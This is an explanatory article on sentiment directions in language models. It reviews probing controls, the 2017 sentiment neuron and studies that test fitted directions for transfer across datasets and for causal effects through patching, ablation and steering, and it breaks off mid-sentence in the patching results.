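# Sentiment directions in language models: transfer across datasets and causal tests

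## What a sentiment direction is and which evidence can establish one

A sentiment direction is a line through a language model's activations along which positive text falls towards one end and negative text towards the other. It has become a common test case in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because sentiment is easy to label and film and product reviews provide many examples. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether such a direction exists and affects the model's predictions. In a transfer test, a direction found on one set of texts should also separate positive from negative text in another set. In a causal test, changing the activations along the direction should change what the model predicts.

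### Directions in the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and keep one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, that vector has 768 entries; in larger models it has several thousand. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its output to them, and the running sum of these contributions is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds to one token comes from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "great" can differ between "great" and "not great". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

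A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector u of length 1, and the projection of a token's vector h onto it is the single number

s = u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u₇₆₈h₇₆₈,

which measures how far along u the point lies. If u is a sentiment direction, s is the token's sentiment activation. It should be high for "wonderful", low for "dreadful" and somewhere in the middle for "table". The same vector has a projection onto every other direction too, and, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this is what would let a model hold many properties at once. Usually u mixes all the coordinates. In the special case where it coincides with one of them, the direction is a single unit, or neuron, of the network.

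The idea that models encode properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back at least to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term, and count 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every property is a direction, appears to be false, because some language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some properties are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for properties that are not. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, layer, property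 and distribution of text. The choice of property can decide the result. In a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Their survey also separates two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that a property can be linearly decoded from the activations (representation formation). The second, which does not follow from the first, is that the later layers use that property when they produce the output (representation use).

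### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

The usual tool for testing decodability is the probe. A researcher runs labelled texts through a frozen model, records the vector h for each, and fits a simple classifier

ŷ = g(w · h + b),

where w and b are the numbers to learn and g turns the score into a probability. The weight vector w, scaled to length 1, is then a candidate for the sentiment direction. A probe that labels 95% of reviews correctly sounds like strong support for it, but the figure can have several less interesting causes.

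One is plain geometry. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments). A flat boundary through the origin can realise

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of the 2ᴺ possible ways to sort the points into two classes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For N no larger than d, this sum equals 2ᴺ: every labelling is separable, including labels assigned by coin toss. Sixty sentences in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small are far inside that range, and even at N = 2d half of all labellings remain separable. Real activations cluster, so the condition of general position may fail, but separable training sets are common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on fitting probes, reports zero training error for 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, among them 26 of 28 layers for a sentiment dataset.

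Testing a probe on held-out texts shows whether it has learned more than chance patterns in its training data. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, includes a probe fitted to random labels on 1,000 examples. On examples outside the training portion, its accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 in three models, no better than guessing. A probe that does well on unseen reviews has therefore picked up something systematic, but this need not be the model's own representation of sentiment. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed fixed wherever the word occurred, a task "which by construction can only be learned by the probe itself". A probe can score well on new sentences in such a task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang proposed judging probes by selectivity,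 the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. Memorisation is a substantial concern for sentiment, because a list of words like "great" and "awful" can be enough to classify many texts.

An untrained network can also support a good probe. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation that passed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a network with random weights. Once that network had about 100 units, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The paper is about vision models, but the mathematical point applies to any network with a sufficiently rich set of features, since a linear readout can recover many variables from them that the network was never trained to represent.

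The dataset can also mislead a probe. If the positive reviews in a collection mostly discuss comedies and the negative ones horror films, a probe that detects genre will appear to detect sentiment. Differences in length, punctuation or a favourite phrase of one group of reviewers could have the same effect. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that a probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with a declared control. For a comparison of two sets of texts, it requires the control to be the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences, but few probing results include one.

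Even a probe that detects exactly the intended property may be detecting something the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the same design was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Most of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the network. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead reduced accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%.

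### Transfer, intervention and their four combinations

Testing for transfer addresses the objection about datasets. Suppose a researcher fits a direction on short template sentences about films, then tests it, without refitting, on news, fiction or another language. The comedies, phrasing and sentence length of the first dataset no longer help, so if the direction still separates positive from negative text, it must track something common to both datasets. This test can be harder to pass than it looks. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test by vector arithmetic but under 30% in a larger one.

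Some confounds, however, persist across datasets. Emotional vocabulary accompanies positive and negative judgements in almost any kind of text, so a direction that responds to individual words will transfer about as well as one that follows the writer's overall verdict. Kutluozen and colleagues include performance in a changed setting among their diagnostics, but treat it only as a necessary condition. In their simulation, the random network performed nearly as well on that test too when it was large enough. Even wide transfer shows only what an outside observer can read from the network. The tense that Ravichander and colleagues recovered might be readable in many corpora without the network ever relying on it.

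Researchers test whether a model uses a sentiment direction u by intervening on it. They might replace the sentiment activation s of one text with the value s′ from another, so that h becomes h + (s′ − s)u, and then run the remaining layers. The part of h orthogonal to u stays the same, so if the model now favours "terrible" where it favoured "great", the change along u caused the difference.

That inference is sound within limits, but a single intervention leaves other explanations open. Disturbing a network almost anywhere may alter its output, so the effect should be compared with that of the same operation along random directions. An effect in one template may also be specific to that template, since the direction could represent a choice between two particular next words and have little to do with sentiment elsewhere. A null result is ambiguous too, because a model may hold the same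 information along several directions and lose little when one is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Transfer and causal effect can thus come apart, which gives four possible outcomes for any candidate direction.

| | Intervening along it changes the output | Intervening along it does not change the output |
|---|---|---|
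| **It transfers to other text** | Candidate for a general variable that the model uses | Readable across texts, but the model may ignore it or rely on other directions |
| **It does not transfer** | Effective in one setting; may stand for something narrower than the label | Probably a quirk of the dataset or of the fitting |

Both answers are matters of degree, and a "yes" to either question requires a suitable control. The answers also apply only to a particular model and layer, as Lee and colleagues would insist.

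### The sentiment neuron of 2017

Both kinds of evidence appeared in rough form in the work that made sentiment a subject for interpretability. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units. Recurrent networks are a type of language model that preceded the transformer, and they read text step by step while updating a single vector of fixed size. This one trained for about a month to predict the next byte, in effect the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels.

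The researchers then ran other review collections through the network and fitted a linear classifier to the vector at the end of each text. On the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of one-sentence film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match an established system that had used 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best.

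The classifier's weights showed the reason for this efficiency. The fitting method penalised large weights, which pushed most of them to zero, and one unit stood out among the rest. On the IMDB collection of full-length film reviews, this unit's values formed two separate humps, one for each class. A threshold on the unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the 0.58-point gap as a sign that nearly everything the network retained about sentiment was in that one unit.

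Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Setting it to +1 produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and setting it to −1 produced reviews such as "A waste of time and money." Positive sentences still appeared repeatedly in the negative case, and one sample opens with "Great little item." The researchers suspected that this happened because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The paper includes samples but does not report how often the text had the intended sentiment, or compare the effect with that of fixing another unit.

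The result is also limited as evidence of transfer. The same unit worked on texts from outside the Amazon data, but the researchers set its threshold with labels from IMDB, and all these datasets consist of reviews. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, accuracy with the full vector barely rose after about ten labelled examples. With all the training data, it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier over word sequences. OpenAI acknowledged that the model performed worse the less a text resembled a review.

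Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment classification depended on the sentiment neuron. They trained classifiers on all units of the released network, on all units except that neuron, and on that neuron alone. They used SST, IMDB, MR (short film reviews) and CR (Amazon customer reviews).

| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
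|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Without the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.66 points, and not at all on SST. Used alone, the neuron scored within a point of the full vector on IMDB, much as Radford and colleagues had found, but about three points lower on the other three datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, 1,000 times over, and most of the resulting SST classifiers beat the one built on the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 units with one favours the larger set, but they also found other single units that rivalled the neuron. The claim that one unit holds almost all the sentiment information therefore needs qualifying, because one unit is nearly enough to classify long film reviews,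 but the other 4,095 are enough without it.

They also showed that the vector at the end of a text mostly reflects the end of the text. Appending the word "Wonderful" to every SST test review reduced the accuracy of the classifier on all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that averaged the network's states over the whole review still scored 89.13%. High accuracy on ordinary reviews had hidden this problem, presumably because reviewers tend to end with their verdict.

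This evidence does not establish whether the network itself relied on the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the inputs to a new classifier, which could still get the same information from its other inputs. They did not alter the running network, so the only test on it was still the samples generated in 2017.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied the question in transformers. They fitted directions that need not coincide with any single unit, measured activations along them on unrelated text, and intervened along them, using random directions for comparison. They published a revised version as Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. This is the central study of sentiment directions because it tests the same directions for both transfer and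 causal effect.

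## Fitting the direction on template sentences and reading it on other text

Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions on sentences that all follow the pattern "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The two slots are filled with either positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". Nothing else varies, so the template avoids the confounds of real reviews.

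The templates use a small vocabulary of eight verbs and 85 adjectives, with 55 of the adjectives used for fitting and 30 for testing. The paper's main text mentions 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives for fitting, but the lists in its appendix contain 31 and 24. Most of the fitting adjectives, such as "superb" and "dreadful", are clearly positive or negative. The test lists also include "modern", "crisp", "ancient" and "noisy", which are positive or negative only in some contexts.

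For each sentence, the researchers recorded the residual-stream vector at the adjective, at a chosen layer, and kept the vector at the verb for testing. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the vector at the adjective depends only on "I thought this movie was" and the adjective itself. Every sentence containing "superb" therefore gives the same vector at that position, whichever verb follows, and the fitting data contain only one distinct point per adjective.

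### Five ways to fit the direction

Let a(x) be the vector at the adjective of sentence x, and let P and N be the sets of positive and negative sentences. The simplest method, mean difference, subtracts one average from the other:

d = (1/|P|) Σ_{x∈P} a(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x∈N} a(x).

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, and averaging dilutes the peculiarities of individual words.

The second method, 2-means clustering, ignores the labels. It searches for two centres, c₀ and c₁, that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to the nearer centre,

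Σ_x min(‖a(x) − c₀‖², ‖a(x) − c₁‖²),

and takes d = c₁ − c₀. The researcher needs labels only afterwards, to decide which end to call positive.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also needs no labels. It finds the unit vector u along which the points vary most, maximising Σ_x (u · (a(x) − ā))², where ā is the average of all the vectors. This can yield a sentiment direction only if sentiment is the largest difference among the points, which the template makes likely. In real reviews, subject matter or style might vary more than sentiment. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) also derives a valence axis by PCA, from 80 pleasant and unpleasant words, but it records the activations while the model classifies each word as positive or negative. The largest variation there may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

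Logistic regression uses the labels. It is the linear probe of the previous section without its constant term, and it fits the weights w so that

1 / (1 + exp(−w · a(x)))

is close to 1 for positive sentences and close to 0 for negative ones.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its direction from the model's predictions. For a unit vector θ, it replaces one sentence's component with that of a sentence of opposite sentiment, in the way the previous section described. Write ℓ_θ(x; p) for the resulting score of a positive next word when x supplied the replacement value, and ℓ_θ(x; n) for the score of a negative one. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to increase

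Σ_{x∈P} [ℓ_θ(x; p) − ℓ_θ(x; n)] + Σ_{x∈N} [ℓ_θ(x; n) − ℓ_θ(x; p)].

DAS thus optimises the causal effect directly, which gives it an advantage in the patching tests of the next section but also more opportunity to fit the particular words in the experiment. Tigges and colleagues measured the model's sentiment prediction by its scores for ten continuations, including "great", "perfect", "terrible" and "awful", and all ten are also among the adjectives used to fit the direction.

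### How closely the five directions agree

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Tigges and colleagues report these values for the first layer of GPT-2 small:

| | DAS | 2-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-means | 0.726 | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.794 | | | |
| Mean difference | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.991 | | |
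| PCA | 0.799 | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.946 | |
| Random direction | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036. The bottom row is therefore what chance would produce, while the lowest cosine between two fitted directions is about twenty standard deviations from zero. The researchers concluded that the methods all give noisy approximations of a single direction.

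Some of this agreement follows from the formulas. When logistic regression starts from w = 0, its first step moves w along Σ_{x∈P} a(x) − Σ_{x∈N} a(x), which is proportional to the mean difference when the groups are of equal size. A fit that stays close to w = 0, for instance because of a penalty on large weights, will closely resemble the mean difference. 2-means would give exactly the mean difference if its two clusters matched the labels. The cosine of 0.831 suggests that 2-means put some adjectives in the wrong cluster.

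The agreement between DAS and the other methods is more informative, because DAS optimises something different. The cosine between the DAS and 2-means directions is 0.726, so about 53% (0.726²) of either direction's squared length lies along the other. The two could still differ considerably in what else they respond to.

All five methods also used the same few dozen adjectives in the same sentence template. If the positive words were more formal or more frequent than the negative ones, each method's direction could partly reflect that difference, and the cosines would be just as high. The agreement shows that the result depends little on the choice of method. Testing whether it depends on the words and the template requires reading the direction on other text.

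### From held-out adjectives to another template

Tigges and colleagues first tested 2-means on adjectives it had not seen, then on the verbs of the film template, and then on adverbs in a different sentence: "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". The method assigns a new vector a to the positive cluster when

(c₁ − c₀) · a > (‖c₁‖² − ‖c₀‖²) / 2.

The direction and the cut-off on the right both come from the adjectives used for fitting, and the researchers adjusted neither for the new text. They fitted a new pair of centres at every layer, so each row below uses a different direction. Layer 0 means the vectors before the first layer has added anything.

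| Accuracy of 2-means (%) | Held-out adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 12 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 11 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.3 |
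| GPT-2 medium, layer 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 24 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

The perfect scores on held-out adjectives are weaker evidence than they seem. All the percentages in that column are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the test used only about a dozen items. A method with 78% accuracy would get all twelve right about one time in twenty.

Although the direction was fitted on adjectives, it also responds to the verbs themselves. At layer 0, before the model has passed any information between tokens, it sorted 83.3% of the verbs correctly in GPT-2 small and all of them in GPT-2 medium. At later layers, some of its success on verbs may come from the adjectives, because a verb in this template always follows an adjective of the same sentiment. The vector at "enjoyed", for example, may contain sentiment from "superb".

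The adverb template is the first real change of setting, and accuracy on it depends heavily on the layer. GPT-2 medium reached 94.7% at layer 11 but only 55.3% at layer 18. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family, accuracy stayed between about 45% and 63% in many of the layers shown. The percentages are consistent with a test of 38 sentences, on which guessing would usually score between 34% and 66%. To use such a direction on new text, a researcher would therefore need labeled examples of that text to choose the layer.

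The many scores of exactly 50.0% may mean that the directions contain no information about adverbs at those layers. But if half of the adverbs are positive, a direction also scores 50.0% when all of them fall on one side of the cut-off. This could happen if a change of template shifts every vector along the direction by a similar amount while leaving the positive adverbs above the negative ones. A measure based on ranking could distinguish these cases because it needs no cut-off.

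### Web text and French

Tigges and colleagues next tested the direction on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages assembled to reproduce GPT-2's training data. They computed sentiment activations for its tokens at the first layer of GPT-2 small, divided the range into 20 intervals of equal width and drew 20 tokens from each. They asked GPT-4 to label each token as positive, neutral or negative, using 20 tokens of context. GPT-4 labelled most tokens at the low end negative and most at the high end positive, with a wide band of neutral tokens in between.

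To measure this, they took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of activations and counted how often GPT-4's label matched the sign of the activation. Logistic regression reached 89%, DAS 86%, PCA 81%, mean difference 80% and 2-means 78%. Random tokens would score well below 50%, because GPT-4 could also answer "neutral" and most words on the web are neutral. A direction fitted on a few dozen film adjectives can therefore pick out emotional words in text on other subjects.

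However, the test covers only the extremes. It checks about one token in a thousand at each end and doesn't measure how many positive or negative words the direction misses in the middle. The labels come from another language model, and the researchers say they gave them only "a cursory human sanity check". The differences between methods are also hard to interpret. Logistic regression and mean difference give directions less than eight degrees apart, yet their accuracies differ by nine points. Either small angles matter a great deal at the extremes or the samples were too small for a reliable comparison. The paper gives no margins of error.

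The test also uses the first layer, where a token's vector still depends mostly on the word itself, so the researchers describe the result as lexical sentiment. The result counters the objection that the direction might be specific to films, but the direction may still respond to individual words rather than to the writer's overall verdict.

The evidence for French is weaker. Tigges and colleagues coloured the opening paragraphs of a French *Harry Potter* by their activation along a direction fitted on English adjectives. In the intermediate layers of Pythia-2.8b, the colours seemed to match the sentiment of the words. The pattern was absent in the first few layers, which they attribute to how the model splits French words into fragments. They call Pythia-2.8b the smallest model with hints of generalisation to other languages, although another figure shows a French example from the 1.4-billion-parameter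 version. They did not count how many words were coloured correctly, and they warn in general that such pictures cannot replace statistical tests.

### Negated words

Negation can change a word's sentiment in context. "Doubt" is a negative word, but "Don't doubt it" is reassuring. If the direction only registered the usual sentiment of individual words, "doubt" should look negative in this phrase at every layer.

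Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples with negated words and compared the sentiment activation at the negated word after the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. In the prompt "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", the activations at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" started negative and became positive over the following layers. Across the 27 examples, the activation changed sign in 100% along the logistic regression direction, 96% for DAS and 2-means, 89% for mean difference and 78% for PCA. The median size of the change, measured around the mean activation, ranged from 44% for PCA to 107% for DAS.

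Of the results that come from reading activations without changing them, this is the paper's best evidence that the direction tracks more than vocabulary. The word stays the same, so only the context can explain why its activation reverses in some sentences. The researchers also found individual neurons that respond to negated words, a mechanism discussed in a later section.

Testing the same words without negation would have been useful. The vector at any token changes between the first and tenth layers, so the value at "doubt" might drift upwards even in "I doubt it". Centring the values on the mean activation removes drift shared by all tokens, but not drift specific to negative words. The examples are also short and easy, with the negation just before the word it affects. When the reversal comes later, as in "A masterpiece, said nobody", a left-to-right model cannot revise the vector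 at "masterpiece", so any correction has to appear at a later token.

### Probes refitted by layer and model size

Most later work on sentiment probes fits a new classifier for every layer and dataset. This shows where sentiment is readable but does not test whether a fixed direction transfers.

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues did this in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) for three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three sets of film reviews (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). For each layer, they tried twelve types of classifier and six ways of turning a review's token vectors into one input, such as taking the last token's vector, averaging all the vectors, or joining their average, maximum and minimum. The table gives the best accuracy with the last token's vector and the best with any of the six methods, with the layer in brackets.

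| Accuracy in % (layer) | SST-2, last token | SST-2, best | IMDB, last token | IMDB, best | Rotten Tomatoes, last token | Rotten Tomatoes, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 93.52 (8) | 94.50 (10) | 90.09 (8) | 94.00 (8) | 87.89 (8) | 89.39 (8) |
| Llama 3B | 95.22 (13) | 95.94 (5) | 91.77 (13) | 95.23 (4) | 89.49 (13) | 90.90 (3) |
| Llama 8B | 95.33 (14) | 96.05 (3) | 92.73 (11) | 95.79 (4) | 91.83 (14) | 92.03 (9) |

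Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is most readable in the middle layers. Their table supports this for the last token, but in the two larger models the best results with combined tokens mostly come from layers 3 to 5. The best layer therefore depends on which tokens are used. A plausible explanation is that information from earlier words takes several layers to reach the last token, while an average over all tokens can pick up a word like "superb" wherever it appears.

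Small differences in the table mean little because each entry is the best test-set score from many combinations. In the 8B model, layer 3 scored 96.05% on SST-2 and layer 14 scored 95.99%, a difference of one review out of 1,821.

The study also compared the probes with the models' own answers when prompted for the sentiment of SST-2 reviews without examples. The 1B model was right 72.10% of the time, against 94.50% for the best probe on its activations. For the 8B model, the figures were 93.41% and 96.05%. The smaller model's activations evidently contained sentiment information that a probe could decode but the model failed to turn into correct answers.

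*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports probing results for four diffusion language models, which fill in or revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right as most models do. The two small models, with 124 million parameters, started at about 81% accuracy at layer 0. One levelled off at around 84% in its upper layers, while the other fell to 77.8% at layer 4 before recovering. The two large models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, started at 88.5% and 86.4% and rose above 97%. The high starting values confirm that a sentiment classifier can do well using vocabulary alone. In the small model that levelled off at 84%, later layers added only about three points, compared with roughly nine to eleven in the large models. The small and large models differ in architecture as well as size, since the small ones share the GPT-2 architecture and the large ones use the Qwen2 and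 LLaMA architectures.

An earlier paper on controlling generated text, *LiSeCo* (2024), trained probes to separate negative texts from others in tweets, Yelp and Amazon reviews, and IMDB film reviews. Accuracy levelled off around layers 10 to 15 in all its models. Mixing sources makes it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one source, but it does not show how well the probe would do on a source left out of training.

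Findings conflict on which layers make specific emotions most readable. Di Palma and colleagues found that joy, anger and four other emotions were most readable in early layers, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that readability peaks in the middle layers across several model families.

### Moving a fixed classifier to new models and domains

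None of these layer-by-layer studies fits a direction on one review collection and reads it on another. Even a test between SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes would show little about transfer, because SST's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. Three papers from 2026 do transfer something unchanged, each in a different sense.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes a probe fitted on SST-2 in the middle layer of Pythia-70m, a very small model, and applies it to larger Pythia models. The models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the method first learns an alignment from 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. In Pythia-410m the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained on that model with labels. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The models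 therefore seem to encode sentiment in corresponding ways. However, the dataset is SST-2 throughout, so any quirk of it that the probe learned would carry over too.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, come closer to testing a change of domain. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Probes refitted on the full activations scored 89.11% and 91.28% on SST-2, and 91.70% and 93.46% on tweets. To test transfer, they trained classifiers on SST-2 or tweets, froze them, and applied them to 20,000 Amazon reviews. Each classifier took as input the model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative" and projections of the activations onto eight directions derived from emotion labels.

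| Accuracy on Amazon reviews (%) | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 92.24 | 94.13 | 92.13 | 94.67 |
| Classifier on the model's preference alone | 92.05 | 95.86 | 92.13 | 95.78 |
| Classifier with emotion projections added | 93.63 | 95.90 | 92.65 | 95.48 |

The frozen classifiers worked on Amazon reviews, but most of that success came from the models' own answers. Adding the projections raised the score by 1.58 points in the best case and lowered it by 0.30 in the worst. A classifier using only the activations would have tested transfer more clearly, but Khan and colleagues report none for Amazon.

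In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest example of moving a fixed direction between domains, though they use a different kind of network. Their sentence-embedding model turns a whole sentence into one vector and is trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They computed a mean-difference direction from the most positive and most negative sentences in one corpus, then compared projections onto it with human ratings in another, using rank correlation, which requires no cut-off. The corpora were EmoBank, which includes letters, blogs, news and fiction; a set of Facebook posts; and Fiction4, which combines Plath's poetry, Hemingway's prose, Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns.

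| Source of the direction | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook | Tested on Fiction4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Fiction4 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On each corpus, a direction fitted on other text scored at most 0.04 below one fitted on the corpus itself. These corpora span a wider range of genres and periods than the text in any of the residual-stream tests. The comparison also uses human ratings across the whole scale, whereas the OpenWebText test used only the extremes.

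Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that neutral sentences, in the middle of that scale, were displaced sideways from the line between the positive and negative ones, so the whole cloud of points formed a curve. The neutral average differed from the positive and negative averages in some way that the sentiment direction does not measure.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. A multilingual embedding model learns to represent meaning independently of wording, so any direction in it should transfer more easily to other text. A model trained to predict the next word has no such objective, and the adverb results for GPT-2 suggest that the choice of layer and cut-off may cause more problems in such a model than the direction itself.

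## Patching, removing and adding the direction

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the sentiment direction affects predictions by changing the activations along it while the model was running. They replaced the sentiment activation with the one from another text, removed it, or added to it.

### Three changes to one vector

As before, h is a token's vector, u the sentiment direction and s the sentiment activation. Directional patching replaces s with the value s′ from a second text:

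h → h + (s′ − s)u.

Directional ablation removes the component along u:

h → h − su.

Activation addition, or steering, adds a chosen multiple α of the direction, whatever value the token had before:

h → h + αu.

For example, in a two-dimensional space with h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the sentiment activation is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the same position in a negative text has a sentiment activation of −1.4, patching moves h by −4 along u and gives (3, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, −2.2). Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and leaves (1.44, −1.08).

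| | Resulting vector | Component along u | Component along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Patching with s′ = −1.4 | (0.6, −2.2) | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Ablation | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | −1.8 |
| Addition with α = −3 | (1.2, −1.4) | −0.4 | −1.8 |

The last column stays the same because (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to u.

The three operations differ in how far they take the model from its normal states. Patching inserts a value that the model produced on real text, although that value may never occur together with the rest of h. Ablation sets the value to zero, which may not be neutral. If most tokens had a sentiment activation near 5, for example, zero would represent unusually negative sentiment. Some researchers therefore insert the average instead. Addition can shift the value by any amount, depending on α. With α = −4, it would match the patch in the example,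 but it would also move a token already at −1.4 to −5.4.

### Flipping predictions in Pythia-1.4b

For the patching tests, Tigges and colleagues fitted directions in Pythia-1.4b on the film templates. They first patched template sentences containing adjectives held out from the fitting, then used the same directions on film reviews from SST.

They reduced the review labels to positive and negative, took phrases from the test portion, and kept only those that the model classified correctly, which removed 17%. They then matched phrases with the same number of tokens to form 460 pairs. They put each phrase into a template ending with "Review Sentiment:" and defined the logit difference as the model's score for "Positive" minus its score for "Negative".

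Matching by length lets each token take its new value from the token at the same position in the other phrase, though the two may have nothing else in common. If "a gripping and clever thriller" were paired with "nobody should watch this film", the word "gripping" would receive the sentiment activation of "should". The researchers matched lengths to make emotional words more likely to line up, but many must still have been in different positions, which probably weakened the effect.

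The table gives two measures. The shift is the average change in the logit difference, where 0% means no change and 100% means it reached its value on the other text. A logit flip means that the logit difference changed sign. Every entry is the best result across the model's layers.

| Directional patching (%) | Templates, shift | Templates, flips | SST, shift | SST, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
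| DAS | 109.8 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4 | 95.5 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2 | 95.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 86.4 | 30.8 | 16.8 |
| Mean difference | 73.9 | 81.8 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| 2-means | 67.2 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 62.7 | 72.7 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Changing one number per token at a single layer reversed more than half of the model's correct judgements on real reviews. The direction came from a few dozen adjectives in one sentence pattern, and random directions had almost no effect. The directions found by 2-means and PCA had a weaker effect, shifting the logit difference on SST by about 20%, against 0.1% for a random direction. These results are in one respect more persuasive, because neither method uses labels or the model's predictions, so neither could have tuned its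 direction to move the output.

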